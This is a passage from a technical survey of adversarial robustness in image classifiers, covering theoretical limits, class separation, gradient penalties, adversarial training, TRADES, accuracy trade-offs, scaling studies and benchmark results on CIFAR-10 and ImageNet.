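This theorem covers every change of label, including correct ones, so it also applies to people. If small changes to an image don't alter what people see, then natural images can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

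To get numbers, Fawzi and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 image generator that takes 100 random inputs, and estimated its smoothness. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the generated images change label, as a percentage of a typical image's length.

| Kind of change | Upper limit for any classifier | Standard WideResNet | Adversarially trained WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is another generated image | 10% | 0.59% | 0.83% |
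| Any change | 10% | 0.02% | 0.20% |

The limit is 50 times the distance that adversarial training achieved against arbitrary changes, so it leaves much room for improvement. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that the large difference between the two rows is avoidable. If a classifier replaces each input with the nearest generated image before labelling it, its distance for arbitrary changes is at least half its distance for changes that stay among the generated images. Finding the nearest generated image reliably is hard in practice, as the attacks on Defense-GAN showed.

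The smoothness assumption fails if natural classes have gaps between them. A smooth generator that produces both cats and trucks from one Gaussian must also produce every stage in between, but a generator with a separate function for each class can skip those stages. In that case, the theorem gives a much weaker limit on robustness or none.

### The gaps between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (not the group that studied boundary thickness) measured these gaps in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). For each image, they found the l∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

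| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The SVHN training figure excludes three faulty examples out of 73,257. Restricted ImageNet also had a handful. In CIFAR-10, any two training images of different classes differ by at least 54 brightness levels in some colour value, while the usual attack changes each value by at most eight.

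If all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier with perfect robust accuracy at radius r exists, and its scores need not be steep. Yang and colleagues construct it from distances, much like the signed distance function:

1. For each class, divide the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class by r.
2. Choose the class with the smallest result.

For any member of a class, the result is 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. Moving the input by r changes each result by at most 1, so no other class's result can fall below that of the correct class. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual radius. No such classifier exists for the two-measurement example from the discussion of non-robust features, because its Gaussian classes overlap.

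The construction needs every possible image of each class, such as cats or dogs, but a dataset contains only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. They found no very close pairs of images from different classes between the CIFAR-10 training and test sets, and argue that such pairs must therefore be rare, if they exist at all.

However, large gaps in a sample are weak evidence that a robust classifier can be learned. If 50,000 images of random noise with 3,072 values each were labeled at random, even the closest two would differ by about 0.9 in some value, by a rough calculation. Images with different labels would be much further apart than those in CIFAR-10, but no classifier could predict the labels of new images. The gaps between benchmark classes do rule out one explanation for low robust accuracy, that photographs of different classes are nearly identical.

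*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that a robust classifier can exist and still be impossible to learn from the available data. For any number of training examples, the paper constructs a family of data distributions with three properties:

- Each distribution has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
- A learning algorithm can find a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy.
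- Averaged over the family, every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51%.

In every one of these distributions, the sign of one particular input gives the label, so an accurate classifier is easy to find. The robust rule must differ between distributions, because otherwise an algorithm could use the same one every time. No one has shown that photographs behave like this worst case, but the theorem means we can't conclude that better training would find a robust classifier just because one exists.

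### Ambiguous images

No classifier can be reliably right about an image that could equally well show a 4 or a 9. Even if such images are rare, they can limit robust accuracy, because a clear 4 also counts as an error if an ambiguous image lies within the attack radius and the classifier labels that image a 9.

When the labels are certain, we can count the unavoidable failures. If two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, the image halfway between them is within ε of both. The classifier can give that image only one label, so it fails on at least one of the two originals. If we pair off as many such images as possible, using each image at most once, there must be at least as many failures as pairs. Yang and colleagues cite two studies that estimated the unavoidable error on standard datasets using optimal transport, a method for finding the best match between distributions.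 Both found it to be zero at typical radii, which agrees with the measured gaps.

Uncertain labels lower the limit further. Suppose people call one image a cat 95% of the time and a dog 5%, and call a second image a dog 60% of the time and a cat 40%. A classifier that labels the first "cat" and the second "dog" agrees with a randomly chosen person 77.5% of the time on average. If the images are within 2ε of each other, a robust classifier cannot give them different labels. It does best by calling both cats, and its average falls to 67.5%. No amount of data or training would recover the ten percentage points lost to robustness.

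In general, ordinary accuracy cannot exceed the average probability of each image's most likely label. Robust accuracy cannot exceed this limit either, and its limit is lower if images with different most likely labels are within 2ε of each other.

The first limit has little effect on CIFAR-10, since the best classifier already agrees with 99.5% of the test labels. The limit at 8/255 is harder to determine because it depends on how people would label images that lie between the photographs in the dataset. Researchers have to model the probability of each label for those images, and a model in which the classes overlap too much will make the limit too low. The calculated limit can be checked against the network with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. If the limit is below that figure, either AutoAttack misses many adversarial examples or the model of the labels is wrong.

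Benchmarks probably understate the problem because their creators chose images that clearly show one class, whereas a classifier in use also receives images of blurred, partly hidden and borderline objects. For those inputs, refusing to answer may be better than a robust guess. An attacker could then alter clear images so that the classifier refuses them, as Shafahi and colleagues point out, but a refusal is often less harmful than a wrong label.

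### The law of robustness

Wrong labels in the training data create a different problem, because a network that fits them has to change its output around individual images. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a small network can do this only by being steep. If a network with p parameters fits n noisy labels in d dimensions, its Lipschitz constant L must be at least of the order of

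√(nd/p)

The idea is easiest to see when every label is +1 or −1 at random and the network has to match them exactly:

1. Fix all the parameters before looking at the data. Because of concentration, the output of the resulting function is close to its average for most inputs if L is small.
2. The values +1 and −1 can't both be close to that average. The function therefore produces at least one of them with a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²).
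3. About half of the n examples have that label, so the chance that the function fits them all is at most about e^(−nd/L²), leaving constants aside.
4. With p parameters of limited size and precision, there are roughly e^p different functions to choose from. The chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²).
5. This is tiny unless p is at least nd/L², which means that L is at least √(nd/p).

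Real labels are mostly predictable, so the full theorem requires only that the labels contain some noise and that the network's average squared error on the training data is below the noise level. Without noise, a smooth function in the class might already be correct everywhere without memorizing anything. The law is close to the best possible, because for points spread evenly over a sphere, placing one smooth bump at each training point fits any labels with a constant L and n(d + 1) parameters.

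For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The law should depend on the effective dimension of the data rather than the number of pixel values, but nobody knows that dimension for photographs. The last column uses 98, the number of directions that account for 90% of the variance.

| Network | √(nd/p) with d = 3,072 | √(nd/p) with d = 98 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million parameters | 12.4 | 2.2 |
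| ResNet-18, 11 million | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| LipNeXt for CIFAR-10, 512 million | 0.5 | 0.1 |

These figures are for images scaled to a length of about 1, and they leave out unknown constants. A slope of 12.4 allows the output to fall from 1 to 0 over 8% of an image's length. CIFAR-10 images have a length of about 14 after the average image is subtracted, so 8% is a distance of about 1.1, ten times the median distance in a standard network. The law is weaker still when there is less noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is wrong. If that share of labels were flipped in a two-class problem, including the omitted noise factor would reduce 12.4 to about 4.4.

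Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments on MNIST, in a discussion they call highly speculative. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts that 1 to 10 million parameters are necessary. For ImageNet, they estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters and suggest that robust networks might not exist yet because current networks are too small.

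The ImageNet estimate depends on two uncertain numbers. It uses 14 million images, but the competition version has about 1.2 million, which lowers the requirement to between 1 and 10 billion parameters. It also assumes an effective dimension in the thousands. Bubeck and Sellke mention another estimate of the dimension, about 40, which would lower the requirement further, to about 50 million parameters. LipNeXt's ImageNet networks have 2 billion parameters, so size may or may not explain their modest certified accuracy.

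The theorem rules out networks that are small, fit noisy labels and are nowhere steep. It leaves several ways to be robust:

- The steepest point may be far from any natural image. Bubeck and Sellke note that the average slope can be exponentially small even when the law applies.
- Training can stop before the network fits the noise.
- The network can have more parameters. This makes a small L possible but doesn't ensure that training finds it, and Vardi and colleagues saw little benefit from width in their experiments.

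Training a small network to copy a large one is not a way around the law, because the small network's own size still counts.

The assumption of concentration also matters. Wu and colleagues proved a version without it, for any data within a bounded region, and the lower limit on L drops to the order of √(n/p). For CIFAR-10 and a million parameters this is 0.22, which still allows a small L. They also proved that L must be at least of the order of n^(1/d) for a network of any size, because packing more points into a bounded region forces conflicting labels closer together. But with 50,000 images, n^(1/d) is 1.004 for 3,072 dimensions and only 1.7 for 20, so crowding matters only if the dataset is enormous compared with its dimension.

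### A version for classifiers

Rescaling a classifier can make its Lipschitz constant as small as we like without moving the decision boundary. Von Berg and colleagues therefore proved a version of the law for class stability, S, which is the average distance from an input to the boundary.

Their proof turns distance back into slope. Among inputs at least S/2 from the boundary, the label (+1 or −1) behaves like a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 4/S, because two such inputs with different labels must be at least S/2 apart. This function can be extended to all inputs without becoming steeper. Concentration ensures that few inputs are closer to the boundary than S/2, so the counting argument applies with 4/S in place of L. A classifier that fits noisy labels must then have an average distance of at most the order of

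√(p/(nd))

When a network has as many parameters as training examples, the distance from an input to the decision boundary is 1/√d of the input's length, where d is the input's dimension. This is the same scale as in untrained random networks. Keeping the distance comparable to the input's length takes about nd parameters, where n is the number of training examples.

The basic theorem covers a finite set of classifiers, such as all networks of one design whose weights have limited precision. For continuous weights, von Berg and colleagues replace the distance to the boundary with the average score gap divided by the Lipschitz constant. Rescaling doesn't affect this ratio either, but it is essentially an average certified radius, which can be much smaller than the true distance. A small network might therefore satisfy this version of the law even if its boundary is far from the data.

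The theorem probably does not apply to good CIFAR-10 classifiers. It requires the trained classifier's error rate on its training images to be lower, by a margin, than the error rate of the best classifier in the set on new data. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, that margin must be at least 2.4 percentage points, so the best classifier's error rate must be at least 2.4%. Real classifiers already have test error rates of 0.5%. The bound also contains an unknown constant divided by the margin, so it becomes looser as the margin shrinks.

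Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with between 128 and 2,048 units per layer, until the networks fitted at least 99% of the training data. They estimated the distance to the decision boundary by increasing the size of an attack until the label changed. The average distance rose with width and then levelled off, and test accuracy followed a similar pattern. Wider convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 also had more distant boundaries.

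These results agree with the law but don't test its formula, since many other theories would also predict that larger networks do better. The fully connected CIFAR-10 networks reached only about 50% test accuracy. Paiton and colleagues found nearly the same distances in an ordinary ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet, so the benefit of size may disappear in better networks. Von Berg and colleagues also trained networks on Gaussian data with increasing variance, which weakens concentration. At high variance, the widest networks had boundaries closer to the data than narrower networks did.

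### From training images to test images

The laws describe networks that fit their training data, but robust accuracy is measured on new images. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the two a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of it for squared error.

They first show that allowing an attack during training does not change the order of the n^(1/d) limit of Wu and colleagues. They then consider only functions whose loss under attack is small, since these are the ones training is likely to find. For these functions, the limit on L does depend on the attack radius, and a larger radius weakens it. Neither result involves the number of parameters.

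The second limit can't be used to draw conclusions about existing image datasets, because it applies only if the number of examples n exceeds (2C/ε)^d. Here d is the dimension of the data, ε is how far the training error is below the noise, and C is an unspecified constant. If C were 1 and ε were 0.13, roughly the noise from flipping 3.3% of labels, the limit would require more than 10²³ examples even for 20-dimensional data. More and colleagues report no experiments.

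A simpler step in their proof is more useful because it applies to datasets of any size. If a function has a Lipschitz constant of L, an attack of size ρ can change its output by at most Lρ. If the function also fits every training label exactly, its squared error on the training data under attack is at most (Lρ)². On new data, no function can have an average squared error below the noise level, with or without an attack. With a noise level of 0.13 and Lρ = 0.1, the error under attack is at most 0.01 on the training data and at least 0.13 on new data. A smooth function that has memorized wrong labels can therefore look robust on its training images and still do much worse on test images, however many parameters it has.

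## Training the boundary away from the data, and the cost in accuracy

Ordinary training does not reward a network for keeping its boundary away from the training images, so methods for increasing robustness change the training objective. They penalize a steep loss around each image or changes in that steepness, or they train on images altered by an attack. A network can often lower such an objective by rescaling its scores, without moving the boundary.

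### Penalties on the input gradient

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed a penalty on the input gradient in the early 1990s to improve accuracy on new data, and Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez applied it to adversarial examples in 2017. The network minimizes

loss at the image + λ × size of the loss gradient at the image

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that this approximates training on attacked images. An l∞ attack of small size ε raises the loss by about ε times the l1 norm of its gradient (the sum of the absolute values), so λ plays the role of the attack radius.

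The approximation can fail badly when the scores are large. The table shows its results for the two-pixel classifier at (0.8, 0.4), with an l∞ radius of 0.15. The boundary is 0.114 away, so the attack succeeds in every row.

| Weights | Ordinary loss | Loss plus gradient penalty | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 10 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Original | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 0.0003 | 0.004 | 2.58 |

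Multiplying the weights by ten almost eliminates the penalized loss, because the loss is nearly flat where the classifier is confidently right. Larger scores make the loss higher and steeper on images the network gets wrong, which discourages this scaling unless the network fits all its training images. Penalizing the gradient of the score gap instead would remove the reward for large scores, but the gap could still become steeper a short distance from a training image.

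Gradient penalties can nevertheless move the boundary in practice. In 2024, Adrián Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained ImageNet transformers with a gradient penalty on unmodified photographs. In the RobustBench results distributed by Croce and colleagues, their Swin-L network has a clean accuracy of 79.36%, compared with 78.92% for an adversarially trained Swin-L, and a robust accuracy of 53.82%, compared with 59.56%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute their success to smooth activation functions. In a ReLU network, the gradient can change abruptly when the image changes slightly, so the gradient at one image is a poor guide to the gradient at nearby images.

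### Penalties on curvature

Curvature penalties address this weakness by discouraging the gradient from changing near the image. The method that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2019 adds the term

(size of [loss gradient at x + hz − loss gradient at x])²

where x is the image, z is a direction of length one based on the sign of the gradient, and h is the length of the step. It needs only one extra gradient, which is far cheaper than a full table of second derivatives.

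The step has to be long enough to show the change in the loss gradient. With the weights multiplied by ten, the gradient has a length of 0.017 at (0.8, 0.4) and 46 at the attacked image (0.65, 0.55), about 2,700 times as long. A step from the first point to the second would show the change, but a tenth of the way along it, the gradient's length is still only 0.05.

Low curvature makes the loss and gradient at an image informative about the loss throughout its neighbourhood. It doesn't move the boundary further away by itself, since a classifier that gives every image the same probabilities has no curvature. But if the loss is nearly linear, and the loss and gradient at the image are both small, the loss stays small everywhere within the radius. In 2019, Chongli Qin and colleagues introduced a training objective that penalizes both the gradient and the largest departure from linearity within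 the radius.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported 41.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Croce and Hein later reduced this to 38.5% with AutoAttack, so the original evaluation slightly overstated the robustness, but most of it was real.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training dispenses with the approximation and searches for the worst nearby image. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form in 2017:

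minimize over the weights: the average over training images of [the maximum over allowed changes δ of the loss at x + δ]

An inner loop approximates the maximum loss with projected gradient descent (PGD). In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), the loop for CIFAR-10 starts at a random point within 8/255 of the training image and takes ten steps of 2/255 per pixel value. Training then updates the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image.

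The loop makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. Using a single attack step takes much less, but the network can then learn a strongly curved loss that defeats only one-step attacks. When this happens, accuracy under many-step attacks can fall to almost zero within an epoch.

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* uses an exact formula for the maximum loss under attack on a linear classifier. The strongest l∞ attack of radius ε reduces the score gap by ε times the l1 norm of the gap's gradient. In the two-pixel example, this norm is 7 and ε is 0.15, so the gap falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.15 × 7 = −0.25. Multiplying a negative gap by a positive factor leaves it negative, so the loss under attack cannot drop below log 2 (about 0.69) until the boundary moves beyond the attack radius. Adversarial training with a strong inner attack therefore can't succeed by rescaling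 alone.

Adversarial training does reward smaller scores around images that remain vulnerable to attack. In the earlier table, dividing the weights by ten lowers the loss under attack from 0.83 to 0.71. This probably helps explain why robust networks are less confident than ordinary ones. Salvatore and colleagues report that when robust networks classify a CIFAR-10 image correctly, they assign the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often assign 95% or more.

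Measurements by Paiton and colleagues showed that adversarial training also moves the boundary itself away from the images. In most cases it increased the number of different classes around an image, and it spread the nearby wrong labels more evenly for every original class except birds and ships.

Moving a decision boundary farther from the data in one norm can bring it closer in another. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* includes a dataset with two examples of the same class, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and a linear classifier whose boundary must pass through (0, 0). Ordinary training moves the boundary toward 2x₁ + x₂ = 0, which is 0.56 from the nearer example in l2 and 0.42 in l∞. Adversarial training with an l∞ radius of 0.25 moves it toward x₁ = 0, which is 0.50 away in both norms, and therefore farther in l∞ but closer in l2.

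Convergence can also be very slow. For any number of training steps, the same paper constructs a dataset on which the loss under attack is still above its minimum by an amount that depends only on the radius.

### TRADES

Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES in 2019. They start by splitting the errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

Ordinary error is the share of clean images that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within the attack radius of the boundary. The table splits CIFAR-10 results from Croce and colleagues into these two errors, for an attack radius of 8/255. Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so the true boundary errors may be higher than shown.

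| Network | Ordinary error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.2% | 94.8% | 100% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 15.1% | 31.8% | 46.9% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 6.3% | 20.0% | 26.3% |

The training objective has a term for each part:

ordinary loss + β × the maximum over allowed changes of the difference between the probabilities at x and at x + δ

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A larger β gives more weight to keeping the prediction stable. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 1 to 6, accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 49.1% to 56.6% and accuracy on clean inputs fell from 88.6% to 84.9%.

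The second term in the TRADES loss does not depend on the correct label, so a network can reduce it by making its probabilities flatter. Dividing the two-pixel classifier's weights by ten lowers this term from 0.13 to 0.001 at a radius of 0.15 without moving the boundary. The ordinary loss limits this flattening because it penalizes low confidence in correct labels. Multiplying the original weights by ten raises the term to 2.6, so TRADES still penalizes a nearby boundary when scores are large, while a penalty on the loss gradient may not.

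### Images close to the boundary

A fixed radius treats all training images alike, although some are much closer to the boundary than others. In 2018, Gavin Weiguang Ding and colleagues proposed MMA, which looks for the nearest boundary point of each correctly classified image and trains the network there, so every image gets its own radius. In 2020, Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues kept the radius fixed but gave more weight in the loss to images whose labels change after fewer attack steps.

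The benefit of such weighting is doubtful. Croce and colleagues list Zhang's network at 89.36% clean and 59.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A 2019 network with the same architecture, which also used extra images but no weighting by distance, has 89.69% and 59.53%. Dorjan Hitaj and colleagues found in 2021 that the weighting also changes the scale of the scores. They took a version trained on CIFAR-10 alone and multiplied its scores by a constant before running the attack. Accuracy fell from 55% to 44%, because part of the boundary's apparent distance from the data had come from a flat loss that weakened the attack.

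Yuancheng Xu and colleagues examined what happens to individual images during adversarial training. They track the nearest boundary point of each image and compute

speed of the boundary away from the image = rate at which the score gap rises at that point / steepness there

If a training step raises the gap by 0.02 at a point where the gap's steepness is 5, the boundary moves about 0.004 further from that point. Researchers found that the boundary moved away from some vulnerable images while moving closer to others.

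Such a conflict is unavoidable when images of different classes are close together. If two of them are 0.3 apart, their distances to a boundary between them add up to at most 0.3, so no boundary can be at least 0.2 from both. But CIFAR-10 images of different classes are much further apart than twice the usual radius, so their conflicts must come from the network, where every change to the weights shifts the boundary around many images at once.

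Xu and colleagues give priority in training to the images closest to the decision boundary. Their WideResNet-28-10 reached 93.69% clean accuracy and 63.89% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zekai Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture on images from a better generative model and reached 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy, which suggests that the training images matter more than their weighting.

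### The cost in accuracy

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks with that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture.

| Benchmark | Robust networks | Their average clean accuracy | Average difference from ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 radius 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ radius 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −7.6 points |
| ImageNet, l∞ radius 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −8.5 points |
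| CIFAR-100, l∞ radius 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −17.5 points |

Only two robust networks beat their ordinary counterparts, both by 0.4 points. The differences are rough, since about half the comparisons use a related architecture instead of the same one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 difference shrinks to −14.0. The table may also understate the loss of accuracy, because many of the robust networks trained on extra images and most of their ordinary counterparts did not.

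Robust networks can also be less accurate than ordinary ones on images altered by something other than an attack. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly and the three robust ones between 22.0% and 38.8%, although adversarial training helps on average across all types of corruption.

Some new methods mainly trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares methods on a small network, PreActResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, a 2020 method reached 81.11% clean and 50.09% robust accuracy, and a 2023 method reached 81.90% and 49.40%. The average of the two accuracies rose by only 0.05 points.

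Combining networks has worked better. MixedNUTS (2024) merges the outputs of a robust network and a more accurate ordinary one. In the tables of Croce and colleagues, it has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the most robust single network. The combination gains almost eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy.

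### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that some conflict between accuracy and robustness can come from the data. In their artificial dataset, the class is 1 or −1, and each input has one strong measurement and many weak ones. The strong measurement equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak measurement has a mean of, say, 0.03 times the class and a standard deviation of 1. One weak measurement is almost useless by itself, but the sign of the average of 10,000 matches the class 99.9% of the time.

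An l∞ attack of 0.06 reverses the averages of all the weak measurements and hardly affects the strong one. Now consider any classifier with 99% clean accuracy:

1. The strong measurement is wrong for 5% of inputs. The classifier errs on only 1% of all inputs, so it must get at least four fifths of this 5% right.
2. Take an input whose strong measurement is right, and reverse its weak measurements. It now looks exactly like an input of the other class whose strong measurement is wrong.
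3. The classifier therefore assigns it to the other class at least 80% of the time.
4. Such inputs make up 95% of the data, which limits robust accuracy to 20% of 95%, or 19%. The remaining inputs cannot raise this limit.

A classifier that uses only the strong measurement has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. No classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have more than 19% robust accuracy, however much data it is trained on.

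In standard image datasets, however, the classes are far enough apart for an accurate and robust classifier to exist at the usual perturbation sizes, as Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues showed. They attribute the loss of accuracy to training methods that fail to generalize, and found that dropout narrowed the gap between robust networks' training and test accuracy. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robustness can require much more data than accuracy does. In their Gaussian example, one training example is enough for high ordinary accuracy, while the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions.

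Real networks overfit in this way. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the robust test accuracy of a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 peaks just after the first learning rate cut, then falls significantly as training continues.

More data also helps. Sven Gowal and colleagues trained WideResNet-70-16 with and without extra images. The figures come from Croce and colleagues.

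| Benchmark | Clean accuracy, without → with extra images | Robust accuracy, without → with extra images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | 85.29% → 91.10% | 57.14% → 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 90.90% → 94.74% | 74.50% → 80.53% |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ | 60.86% → 69.15% | 30.03% → 36.88% |

Both accuracies rose on every benchmark, so the loss of accuracy measured in today's networks is partly due to a shortage of data. This result is compatible with the argument of Tsipras and colleagues, which concerns the best possible classifiers. Networks that fall well short of those classifiers can improve both accuracies, even if the best classifiers face a trade-off between them.

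On CIFAR-10, most of the loss in clean accuracy has disappeared. The network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 500 million images has 93.68% clean accuracy, about one point below the ordinary network in RobustBench and six points below the best ordinary classifier. Its boundary is still within 8/255 of at least a fifth of the test images it classifies correctly. Better generalization has so far done more to restore clean accuracy than to close the gap between clean and robust accuracy.

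### The best results so far

These are the highest robust accuracies in the tables of Croce and colleagues:

| Benchmark | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ radius 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 radius 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ radius 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, l∞ radius 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

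The CIFAR-10 record is lower than the 75.28% that Bunzel lists for a network called MeanSparse. Croce and colleagues give 73.10% for MeanSparse, with the same clean accuracy. Any attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lower figure is closer to the true value. MeanSparse takes a trained network and replaces small deviations in its internal features with their average. This makes the gradient zero for those deviations, which may have weakened the attacks behind the higher figure. The tables include six pairs of a MeanSparse network and an unmodified network of the same design, and the unmodified network is more robust in every pair.

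Small differences on ImageNet mean little. The evaluation uses 5,000 images, so the first network's lead over the second, 59.68% to 59.56%, amounts to six images. The choice of images matters more. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list the second network at 62.3% under AutoAttack on a random sample of 1,000 images.

### Scaling adversarial training

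To find out whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. They used seven settings of the image generators, which produced images of different quality. One of their formulas for the resulting loss is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Neither a larger network nor more images can reduce E. In the fitted formula, worse images raise both B and E.

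The fit showed that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its amount of data. With the same training compute, a network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. A larger budget of more than 10²¹ operations produced the 73.71% record.

Even with perfect generated images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available in 2024. These estimates extrapolate roughly a billionfold beyond the largest run and assume the same training method and family of networks. Converting the fitted loss to accuracy adds further uncertainty. The finding that scaling takes a great deal of compute is more certain than the exact ceiling.

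They then tested whether people would do better. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of these images and got about 64% right on average. If people also got the other 7,371 right, their accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4 would score 85.31% on the same assumption.

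Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy is 79.49% and the estimate for people is 96.46%.

The agreement between the two 90% figures may be a coincidence. As the researchers note, 90.46% isn't human robust accuracy, because the attack targeted the network, not the people. Attacking a different network would produce different images, and attacking a more robust one might make more of them invalid. The network's revised score also had to rise, since only images it got wrong were removed. The study does show that a radius of 8/255 can change what some CIFAR-10 images depict, so 100% isn't a sensible target at that radius.

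Progress on the benchmark has been slow since then. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to each image, then smooths it with a filter that keeps edges sharp. With adversarial training, this reached 74.32% accuracy under standard AutoAttack and 73.00% under a version that averages over the noise. It used about 35% of the record holder's training compute, but its clean accuracy was only 90.12%. RobustBench does not accept defences that are random at test time, such as this one. Stalder and colleagues suspect that masked gradients explain some of the gains at larger radii, though accuracy at the usual radius also improved under an attack designed to avoid the masking.

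Bartoldson's group has turned to using more computation when a model runs. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) describe CIFAR-10 robustness as still unsolved and study models that answer questions about images. In earlier work, letting OpenAI's o1-v reason for longer reduced the success rate of one set of image attacks only from 46% to 39%. McDonald and colleagues found that extra computation helped much more when adversarial training had already made the model fairly robust, so it complements such training rather than replacing it.

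Scaling looks more favourable for text. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) analyses spam classifiers based on language models of different sizes. The compute needed to bring one attack's success rate below 10% grew more slowly than model size, and its share of pretraining compute fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%. That target is much less demanding than correct labels at every point within a radius, and adversarial training with a weaker attack did not reach it at any model size.

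### Labels that survive too much

A boundary can also be too far from the data. If an image's true class changes at a distance of 0.3 and the classifier keeps its label out to 0.4, the classifier is wrong between those distances. Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues called this excessive invariance in 2018. A certificate of radius 0.4 would guarantee that the label stays the same throughout that radius, including where it is wrong.

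In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits so that people saw a different digit, while keeping the changes within the radius a network was trained or certified to withstand. The robust networks kept the original label, which was now wrong. Defences against ordinary adversarial examples made networks worse on these images, so there is a tradeoff between the two kinds of error.

Researchers have certified MNIST networks at l∞ radii of up to 0.4, but the closest two training digits of different classes are only 0.737 apart. The image halfway between them is within 0.37 of both and can receive only one label, so no network can classify both digits correctly and robustly at a radius of 0.4.

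Tramèr and colleagues argue that excessive invariance comes from features that are more robust than the class itself. Suppose all the cats in a dataset are in bright photographs and all the dogs in dark ones. Changing the overall brightness takes a large perturbation, while a smaller one might turn the shape of a cat into that of a dog. A network trained for a large radius would do best to rely on brightness, and it would still classify the image as a cat after the shape had changed. Test images with the same link between brightness and class would not reveal the mistake.

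Benchmarks can reward a network for keeping an image's original label even after an attack has changed what people see in it. For about 280 of the attacked images from Bartoldson and colleagues, most people agreed with the network's new label. RobustBench counts that label as an error, so a network that kept the original one would score higher. Rahul Rade and Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli argued in 2021 that adversarial training pushes the boundary needlessly far in some directions, which reduces accuracy. Their method adds training images from beyond the attack radius, labelled by an ordinary network. It reached 91.47% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 62.83% on attacked ones.

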